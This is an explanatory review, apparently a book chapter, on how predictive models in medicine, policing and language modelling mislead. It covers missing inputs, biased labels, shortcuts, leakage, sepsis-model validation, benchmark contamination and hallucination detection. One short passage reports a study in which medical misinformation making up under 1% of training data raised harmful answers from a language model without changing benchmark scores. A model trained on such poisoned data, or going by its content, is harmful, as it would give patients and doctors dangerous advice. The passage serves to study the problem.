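The model did better without any blood test results than with real results plus statistically imputed ones. The researchers drew the random values near the average separately for patients who deteriorated and patients who did not, which gave this method an unfair advantage. The random values still raised the average score of the stable patients from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100, which led to more false alarms.

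Normal values probably work well here because doctors on these wards rarely order a lactate test for someone who looks well. In a separate experiment, giving a simple model data on whether doctors had ordered blood tests, but not the results, raised its AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. The main comparison does not prove that normal values are better in general, because Sim and colleagues changed the inputs to a finished model designed around normal values, the kind of mismatch that Tsvetanova and colleagues warn about. A model built with multiple imputation might have performed better with that method. Seven of the 13 authors worked for AITRICS, a company with an interest in the result.

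### A leukaemia model that met unexpected gaps

Developers cannot always foresee which inputs will be missing. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes connecting a model called CLL-TIM to a Danish hospital record system. The model predicts whether someone newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. It combines 28 algorithms and 84 variables. Its developers had prepared it for missing data. Some of its algorithms accept blanks, others receive the median in place of a missing value, and extra inputs mark certain values as unknown.

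The researchers then examined 1,480 patients diagnosed from 2018 onwards. Disease stage, one of the most important inputs, was missing for 72% of them but for none of the patients in the development data. A key genetic result was missing for 91%, compared with 21% in the development data. Doctors had recorded most of this information, but as free text that the software could not read. For the development data, staff had typed it into structured fields by hand. The new gaps therefore reflected how the hospital stored its records rather than how ill the patients were.

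The model became less accurate after deployment but did not fail completely. CLL-TIM attaches a confidence level to each prediction. Among patients it classed as high-risk with high confidence, 72% went on to have an infection or treatment in the original test, compared with 58% after deployment. Only a quarter of its predictions after deployment had high confidence. The overall share of missing inputs was similar for right and wrong predictions, so Agius and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of a few key inputs, especially the stage. The stage was never missing in the development data, so the model had no examples to learn from when it was. The hospital now has staff enter the stage and the genetic result in structured form.

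### Filling in or refusing to predict

The argument for imputing missing values at the bedside is that many models otherwise produce no result. The standard leukaemia score, CLL-IPI, needs all five of its inputs, and the Danish system could have calculated it for only 7 of 1,099 patients. Imputing two of the inputs would have raised that number to 32.

A system can also do better than inserting an average. In *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (2021), Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues estimated missing values from the patient's other characteristics, including some that the prediction model did not use. In data on cardiovascular patients, this gave an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for mean imputation, and improved calibration. In a companion study, *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models* (2021),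 by Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues, the 95% intervals around the imputed values contained the true value about 95% of the time. The benefit was sometimes small when a single input was missing, and the method seemed most useful when several were.

These results depend on an imputation model that suits the local patients. When Nijman and colleagues used an imputation model from a different group of patients, calibration got worse, and they recommend updating the model for each new setting. A hospital that installs a risk model therefore has to maintain the imputation model as well.

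Refusing makes most sense when someone can still obtain the missing value. Much of the missing information was in the doctors' notes, which makes the figure of 7 in 1,099 a weaker argument against refusing than it looks. A message naming the missing fields might have led someone to fill them in, while an imputed score gives no reason to look. Refusing is also safer when a key input is missing for a reason that did not occur in the training data, as with the broken analyser, because no method can learn from past gaps how to handle it. It is a poor choice when there is no time to get the value, as with the patient already under anaesthetic.

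Either policy can disadvantage people with little access to health care. Hong and colleagues note that underserved groups may have sparser records. A system that makes no prediction when data are missing will more often leave these groups without a score, while one that treats a missing test as a sign of good health may underestimate their risk.

### What the user should see

A score should come with a list of its imputed inputs, showing the value used for each, its source and, if it was carried forward, its date. Showing how much the score depends on the missing data would help most. For the toy patient, the screen could show the 8% based on an assumed normal lactate next to the 50% for a high one, so the doctor can see that the test is worth ordering. If both figures were close to 8%, the missing test would hardly matter.

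Many decision-support systems explain a score by listing the factors that raised or lowered it. If the list includes "normal lactate" when nobody measured lactate, the explanation contains a fabricated finding, and a doctor might skip a test they had planned to order.

There is little evidence on whether clinicians accept imputed inputs. Digitale and colleagues expect a value carried forward to make sense to clinicians, because doctors also tend to assume a measurement hasn't changed until they repeat it. They consider a group average harder to interpret, since it means little for an individual patient. No clinicians used the predictions in their experiment, so it did not test these arguments.

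CLL-TIM shows doctors the risk, the model's confidence and the main factors behind each prediction, and a council of clinicians assessed it before the hospital made the results visible. The confidence level is informative, since high-confidence predictions scored 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for all predictions together. But the evaluation used past patients, so it measured accuracy, not whether doctors trusted the scores or changed their decisions because of them. Doctors also can't tell from a single confidence level which missing result would improve the prediction.

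## How the choice of training cases and labels misleads a predictor

A predictor learns from past cases that somebody selected and labelled. A label is the recorded answer that the predictor learns to reproduce, such as "developed sepsis" or "cost $8,000". If the label measures the wrong thing, or the training cases differ from the cases the system is used on, the predictor can mislead even when it has every input it needs and does what its developers trained it to do.

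### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software should find the patients who need the most care, but there is no record of how much care each patient needs. Developers can get each patient's costs from insurance claims, so they usually train the software to predict cost.

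Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The tool used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's total cost in the next year. Patients in the top 3% of predicted cost automatically qualified for extra care.

The score forecast cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill they were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest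 other reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, distance from care, less trust in doctors and discrimination.

In a simulation, they replaced the healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients in the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a hospital can't know in advance, so a real predictor would achieve less. The researchers also trained three new predictors that differed only in their label:

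| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.83).

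The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Later work has returned to this case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels, so developers could run such a check before building the full model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of inputs. An input can do harm when the label stands in for something else, as cost does for illness. If patients who live far from a clinic cost less to treat but are just as ill, a cost model that uses distance as an input will score them lower.

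### X-ray models that recognised the source of the image

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Positive images were scarce, so they often took all the positives from one collection and all the negatives from another. A network could then predict the label from any consistent difference between the collections, even the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side.

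DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in radiographs. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. All the images in the second came from one region of Spain. On images held out from the dataset they were trained on, the models had an AUROC above 0.99. On the other dataset, it was 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset the model was trained on. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the models lost roughly half their advantage over guessing.

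A drop like this could have other causes, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's estimated chance of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive patient, it fell only from almost 100% to 99%. Hardly any of 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches had as much effect. Because this test used only one pair of images, it shows how strongly a marker can affect the output but not how often a marker determines the result. The models had also learned some real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the models' performance to those signs.

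These models probably put few patients at risk. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science department, that clinical use of the models was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

As a remedy, DeGrave and Janizek propose in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. Follow-up work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

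### Outcomes that are recorded only for some cases

In the previous examples every case had a label, but often an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. If a court doesn't release someone, it can't learn whether they would have reoffended.

Suppose that 100 defendants look identical in the records, but judges can see in person that 60 have a stable home. They release those 60, of whom 6 reoffend, and detain the other 40, of whom 16 would have reoffended. (These numbers are invented.) A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with this record, although the true average is 22%. If the court then relies on the model and releases all 100, 22 will reoffend instead of the predicted 10.

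In policing, the prediction can also influence which crimes enter the next round of training data. In another invented example, every ten patrols in district A find three crimes and every ten in district B find two, so A has 60% of the crime. The city splits its 100 patrols equally at first, then assigns them in proportion to the crimes found in the previous round.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | A's share of crimes found |
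|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 3 | 69 | 31 | about 21 | about 6 | 77% |

The first round gives the right answer because the patrols were equal. From then on, A's count is higher because it has both more crime and more police. By the tenth round, A's share is 98%, although crime in the two districts has not changed. If the districts had equal crime but old records sent 60 patrols to A at the start, the split would stay at 60 to 40 and the mistake would never show up in the data.

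Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that if patrols find crime at a rate of 10% in one district and 11% in another, a system that keeps adding those crimes to its records ends up sending every patrol to the second district. They then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past police records and survey-based estimates of drug use. The estimates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but the simulation settled on 100%. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it, even though the researchers assumed that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

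Their correction discards some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the system keeps only 10% of the crimes found there and 90% of those found in the other. The extra patrols no longer inflate that area's count. With this correction, the simulation settled close to the right split.

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, to the city's drug crime records. Surveys suggested that drug use was similar across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the software sends them, its forecasts for the targeted places kept rising relative to those for other places.

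These are simulations, and PredPol objected to the choice of crime. The company told Mic that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Burglary and car theft should produce a weaker loop, since victims report many of these crimes. The Markup (2021) describes a Los Angeles study by PredPol's founders, which found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but analysts often work from the same police records, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

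### Watson for Oncology and its hypothetical patients

Developers can also write training cases instead of collecting them. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In 2018, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* described internal IBM slides from the previous summer. According to the slides, the training used a small number of hypothetical patients, and the recommendations came from a few specialists for each cancer type. The slides largely attributed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" to this training.

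Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) reports that Watson recommended treating a severely bleeding patient with a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. Invented training cases contain only what their authors think to include, so they can easily omit complications and unusual combinations of illnesses. Public accounts do not establish whether such omissions caused this error. Using a few specialists' choices as labels also trains a system to match their preferences, even if other treatments work better.

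Memorial Sloan Kettering did not dispute the use of hypothetical cases, but told Advisory Board (2018) that the training had begun with real patients' data before IBM moved to synthetic cases. It believed that the unsafe recommendations came up during system testing and did not go to patients. Fortune (2018) also reported that no patients were harmed, and IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date. According to Healthcare Dive, however, a doctor at a Florida hospital complained to IBM that the product was unusable for most cases. The reports support the conclusion that Watson's training was narrow and some of its advice was dangerous, but they give no error rate.

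### False statements in training text

In pretraining, a language model's label is the next token in the text, whether or not the sentence is true. Suppose 70 of 100 passages on a subject repeat a myth and 30 correct it. A model that fits this text well gives the myth a probability of about 70%, and software that always picks the most probable continuation will repeat it every time. This error occurs because most of the text on the subject is wrong, even though there is plenty of it, whereas errors on facts that appear only once occur because there is too little text about them.

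Even a small amount of false training text can make a model give more harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues introduced medical misinformation amounting to far less than 1% of the training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer relying on them would have missed the problem.

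Errors can also pass from one model to another, as when developers trained other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts. With text, this creates a loop like the one in policing. If a model repeats the myth every time and its answers enter the next corpus, the myth's share rises above 70%. The loop can also erase rare facts. If one document in 1,000 states a fact, and a model that reproduces this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, a later model trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact. Keeping the original human text in the corpus prevents this loss, but it also keeps the original errors.

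### When more data would help

More data of the same kind reduces random error, such as occasional typing mistakes in a label or the uncertainty of a small sample, but it does not correct a label that measures the wrong thing. The cost-based tool had learned from a national dataset, and more claims would only have improved its forecasts of cost. More arrests from the same patrols, more copies of a myth, or more hypothetical patients written by the same few specialists would reinforce the existing error. Data gathered differently helps, such as crimes found by randomly assigned patrols, or real patients with the complications that the written cases left out.

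The effect of adding data is harder to predict when models can rely on shortcuts. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on chest X-rays from one hospital, then added images from a second. They tested each model on both hospitals and recorded its accuracy on the group it handled worst, for example patients with pneumonia at the second hospital. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included that hospital.

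The likely cause is that diseases are more common in some collections than in others. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images from one hospital and 1.3% of those from another, so a model trained on both can improve its guesses by recognising where an image came from. In 37 of the 47 comparisons, accuracy rose for cases where the image's source suggested the correct diagnosis and fell for cases where it suggested the wrong one. Extra data almost always helped with detecting enlarged hearts, which are easier to detect, but often made pneumonia detection worse.

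Having more images did help somewhat. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined datasets to the size of the original one, the share of comparisons in which results got worse rose from 43% to 51%. They also discarded images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals, which removes the statistical link between hospital and disease. This often improved the results, but sometimes the balanced model did worse than both the model trained on one hospital's images and the model trained on all the images from both.

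## How validation lets unreliable models through

Validation means testing a finished model on cases that its developers did not use to build it. It should expose a model that relies on side markers in X-rays or has learned from a poor label, but such models often pass because the test cases have the same flaws as the training cases.

### Training, tuning and test data

Developers usually split their cases into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and the developers use the tuning set to choose between versions of it, such as ones with more or fewer decision trees. They use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new cases.

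The tuning set can't provide a fair estimate of how the chosen model will do on new cases, because the version that scores best on it does so partly by luck. If 100 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no cases, they average 50 correct answers, but the best of them will typically get 62 or 63. On new cases, that model would drop back to about 50. If a developer adjusts a model after seeing its test results, the test set becomes a second tuning set, and its scores can be inflated in the same way.

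When cases are scarce, setting some aside for testing leaves too few to learn from. Mi and colleagues recommend bootstrapping instead. The software creates a new dataset of the same size by drawing cases at random from the original data, allowing repeats. It builds a model on the new dataset and compares the model's scores on the new and original data. The average difference over many rounds estimates how much a model's score on its own training data overstates its performance on new cases. Developers subtract this amount from the score of the model built on all the original data.

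Both methods are forms of internal validation, which uses a single dataset. They can show only that a model works on more cases selected, recorded and labelled in the same way. The hospital tool that predicted cost instead of illness would pass, because its test patients are also labelled by cost. External validation uses data from another place or period.

### Three ways for the answers to leak

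*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious link between a model's inputs and the answer it should predict, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The link is absent in real use, so tests usually overstate how well the model will perform. The paper lists eight types of leakage, and the three below cover many of the ways it happens.

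A common mistake is to prepare the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Suppose a developer has 20 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 meaningless yes-or-no inputs. By luck, about 20 of the inputs will match the outcome in at least 15 patients. If the developer picks one of these and only then sets aside ten patients for testing, that input will match the outcome in about three quarters of the ten, but in only half of all new patients. Filling in missing values before the split also leaks information between the training and test data. Mi and colleagues therefore insist on drawing the bootstrap samples first and filling in missing values within each one.

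A second mistake is to put data from the same person in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue samples, but trained and tested its model on different observations of the same patients. A model can score well on such a test by recognising a patient's tissue.

The third mistake is to include a predictor recorded after the outcome. Another study used blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. Patients normally get these drugs after a diagnosis, so the drugs point the model to patients whose high blood pressure is already known and don't help it find undiagnosed ones.

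In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest table, from May 2024, in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts come from 41 separate publications with different methods, so they don't give an overall rate. One review found problems in 156 of 171 legal studies, and another found them in 3 of 15 medical studies. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests the total is a vast underestimate. Most of the reviewers in the 2023 survey read only the papers and not the code, where many errors go unnoticed.

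Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code in one field, the prediction of civil wars. Of 12 papers that shared their code and data, four reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, the kind of formula used in the toy sepsis example. Those four were the only papers with leakage. One filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two misused a dataset with imputed values, and one included inputs that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

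Small test sets were a separate problem. In one of the other eight papers, the test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's reported AUROC was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built and tested the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals installed the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) later reported an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine.

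Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. The share of alerts that were correct follows from three numbers:

share correct = sensitivity × base rate / alert rate = 0.330 × 0.066 / 0.181 ≈ 0.12

About one in eight of the model's sepsis alerts was correct. Alerts sent to random patients would have been correct 6.6% of the time, so the model's alerts were correct slightly less than twice as often as random ones. The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. In a hospital with half the rate of sepsis, if the model caught the same share of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised false alarms for the same share of other patients, only 6% of its alerts would be correct.

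University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore predicting sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

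Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher alert threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that measured how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions. The model's AUROC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to chance, using only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

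### How the newer version does

Version 2, released in 2022, performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, each of which had retrained version 2 on its own patients. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Excluding scores recorded after doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test lowered version 2's range only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90.

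These figures leave out the 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria in their first hour with no blood count available.

What counts as one prediction also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 in two ways at three Boston-area hospitals. The table compares these results with those from the four health systems, using alert thresholds that caught about 60% of sepsis cases when counted per hospital stay.

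| Evaluation | What counts as a prediction | AUROC | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | Highest score in each stay | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Four health systems | Every score, for sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% |
| Boston area | Highest score in each stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Boston area | Hourly scores, for sepsis within 8 hours | 0.62 | 4% |

Counting one score per stay makes the model look more accurate than it is. In the Boston-area study, this method ignored any false alarm that occurred more than eight hours before a patient developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger an alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The drop to 0.62 was probably larger than elsewhere partly because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour and used a version of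 the model that had not been retrained locally.

Even the definition of sepsis changes the measured performance. Dutta and colleagues checked the same set of scores against three established definitions. Depending on the definition, between 1.2% and 2.9% of patients had sepsis, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

### Prediction models for COVID-19

Reviews of COVID-19 models show how common weak validation was when researchers worked in a hurry. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 62 after screening for relevance and quality, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

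In an earlier version of the review, which covered 61 studies, Roberts and colleagues reported that 47 had tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of those test datasets already contained the training data. Some studies compared COVID-19 patients with children who did not have the disease, so a network could have scored well by telling children from adults.

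In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed a wider range of models, and they updated the review until 2022. They found 731 new models or validations of existing ones. The final update assessed the risk of bias in the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how it would progress. The risk was low for only 29, high for 545 and unclear for 32. The most common faults were too few patients and poor evaluation.

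A high risk of bias means that a model's reported performance is not trustworthy, though the model itself may be sound. Wynants and colleagues named five models that had performed adequately in studies with a low risk of bias, but still recommended validating them further before clinical use.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Wrong probabilities can lead to wrong treatment even when the ranking is good. Take 300 patients in three equal groups and two predictors, A and B (the numbers are invented):

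| Group | Patients who fell ill | Risk given by A | Risk given by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 low-risk patients | 2 | 2% | 20% |
| 100 medium-risk patients | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 high-risk patients | 30 | 30% | 90% |

Both predictors put the groups in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.76. But A predicts 42 illnesses, the correct number, and B predicts 160. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they will treat 100 patients if they use A and all 300 if they use B.

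A hospital can correct model B's scores by replacing each one with the fraction of its own patients who fell ill at that score. Poor ranking is harder to fix, because relabelling the scores can't separate patients who received the same score.

Version 2 of the Epic model needs this kind of local adjustment. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied between hospitals could cause far too many alerts or too few. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with the observed frequency of sepsis. The average gap was 5 to 7 percentage points, although fewer than 3% of patients had sepsis.

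### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is a form of leakage in language models in which the training text contains the test questions. Many benchmarks are public, and people copy and discuss their questions online. A high score may then partly reflect memorization.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the 513 questions they sampled, a web search returned both the correct answer and a good part of the wording. A question's presence on the web does not prove that any model trained on it. They used a formula with a fixed factor of 0.4 to estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to accuracy, and did not measure the effect.

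They also had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 other questions to describe key terms indirectly. Across six models from 2024 and 2025, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The models may have memorised the original wording, but the rewriting may also have made the questions harder or less clear. The figures are also inconsistent, since the paper's breakdown by subject gives a drop of 11.5 points instead of 7. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the test.

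Another experiment gives better evidence of memorisation. Reddy and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options in each question, told the models the right answer and asked for the missing text. The models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time on average. Knowing a subject doesn't reveal how someone worded a wrong answer, though some options, such as the next number in a series, are easy to guess. The paper's headline figure, signs of memorisation in 72.5% of questions, is much weaker evidence because it also counts cases where a model filled in a single missing word, which can often be guessed from context.

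Contamination can also change which model looks best. Reddy and Karmakar cite MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to avoid contamination. Models scored lower on it, and their ranking changed. Contamination varies between tests, however, and AA-Omniscience shows little sign of it.

Mistakes in the answer key also distort scores, and they matter most for strong models. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time would score about 93%. Of the roughly seven answers marked wrong in every 100, about five would be correct answers marked against a faulty key. A model that scored 98% would be suspect, because it must have given the official wrong answer to at least three of the five faulty questions in every 100. It may have memorised the key, or it may share a misconception with the people who wrote it.

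### What the safeguards miss

Splitting the data by person and by date prevents some leaks. Splitting by person keeps all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, and splitting by date takes the test cases from a later period than the training cases. But neither split exposes a predictor recorded after the outcome. For example, blood pressure drugs will predict high blood pressure just as well in next year's records.

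Testing a model at a second site reveals shortcuts that work only at the first, but results may still differ at a third. The first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Testing at a second site also can't reveal a flaw that both sites share. For example, the four-system study counted patients as having sepsis only if cultures and antibiotics were ordered, so if every doctor missed a patient's sepsis, the study would record an alert for that patient as a false alarm.

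With a locked test set, an independent organiser keeps the answers secret and scores each entry, so developers can't use the test cases to choose inputs or fill in missing values. They can still submit many versions and keep one that scored well by luck, and secrecy doesn't correct a wrong answer key. Kapoor and Narayanan add that fields that rely on such contests may focus on a single accuracy figure and neglect other qualities.

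Reporting standards make errors easier to find. Both the four-system study and the study by Dutta and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a guideline on what to report about a prediction model. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed an "info sheet" of 21 questions about leakage, and found that it would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. However, a researcher may fill in the sheet wrongly, and reviewers can't check the answers without the code and data. A study can also follow a reporting standard and still use a poor label.

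A silent trial comes closest to real use. Dutta and colleagues had version 2 score patients in real time without showing doctors the scores, so later results couldn't leak in. The doctors' suspicions could still influence the scores. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 overall and 0.75 when only scores from before the first lactate test order were counted, although a measure of alert precision improved. The AUROC didn't drop when scores were cut off at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to alerts, so their responses need to be monitored after release.

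## Detecting fabrication from repeated answers and internal signals

Validation estimates how often a system is wrong across many cases, but someone reading a single answer wants to know whether that answer is wrong. Several kinds of detector try to determine this without consulting outside sources. They use the probabilities a model gives its own words, the differences between its answers to the same question, the confidence it states, or its internal activity. Most are better at detecting a model's uncertainty than its errors.

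### Word probabilities

The simplest detector multiplies the probabilities that a model gave the tokens of its answer and treats a low result as a warning. Every extra token lowers the product, so detectors usually take the geometric average instead, to avoid penalising long answers. This average can hide a single doubtful word. If nine tokens in a ten-token sentence each have a probability of 99% and the tenth, a year, has 10%, the average is still about 79%.

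Variation in phrasing causes the opposite error, making a model look uncertain about a fact when it is certain. Suppose a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris, but assigns a probability of 40% to "Paris", 35% to "It's Paris" and 25% to a full sentence. Its most probable reply has a probability of only 40%, as it might if the model were guessing between three cities. An unusual phrasing gets an even lower probability, although the model is just as certain of the fact.

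### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature that lets the answers vary.
2. Group the answers that entail each other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. Another language model makes these judgements.
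3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group or, if the probabilities are unavailable, count the answers.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, where p is each group's share: entropy = −Σ p ln p.

If the ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the counting version gives

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

The entropy of ten answers, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), reaches its maximum of 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. It is 0, the best possible score, when they all have the same meaning, even if they are all wrong.

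The grouping can also fail. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others, the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect only wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons, such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. They stated that the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

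Tests of semantic entropy used six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and school mathematics, and some came from Google searches. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning, a probe, and asking the model whether its answer was true all scored between 0.69 and 0.70.

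More recent models can be harder to check. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared detectors based on word probabilities, repeated answers and verdicts from language models acting as judges. On trivia questions, the best detector of each kind had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and only 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But on questions about people and things of varying fame, the best detector did slightly better for GPT-4o (0.80) than for Llama (0.77).

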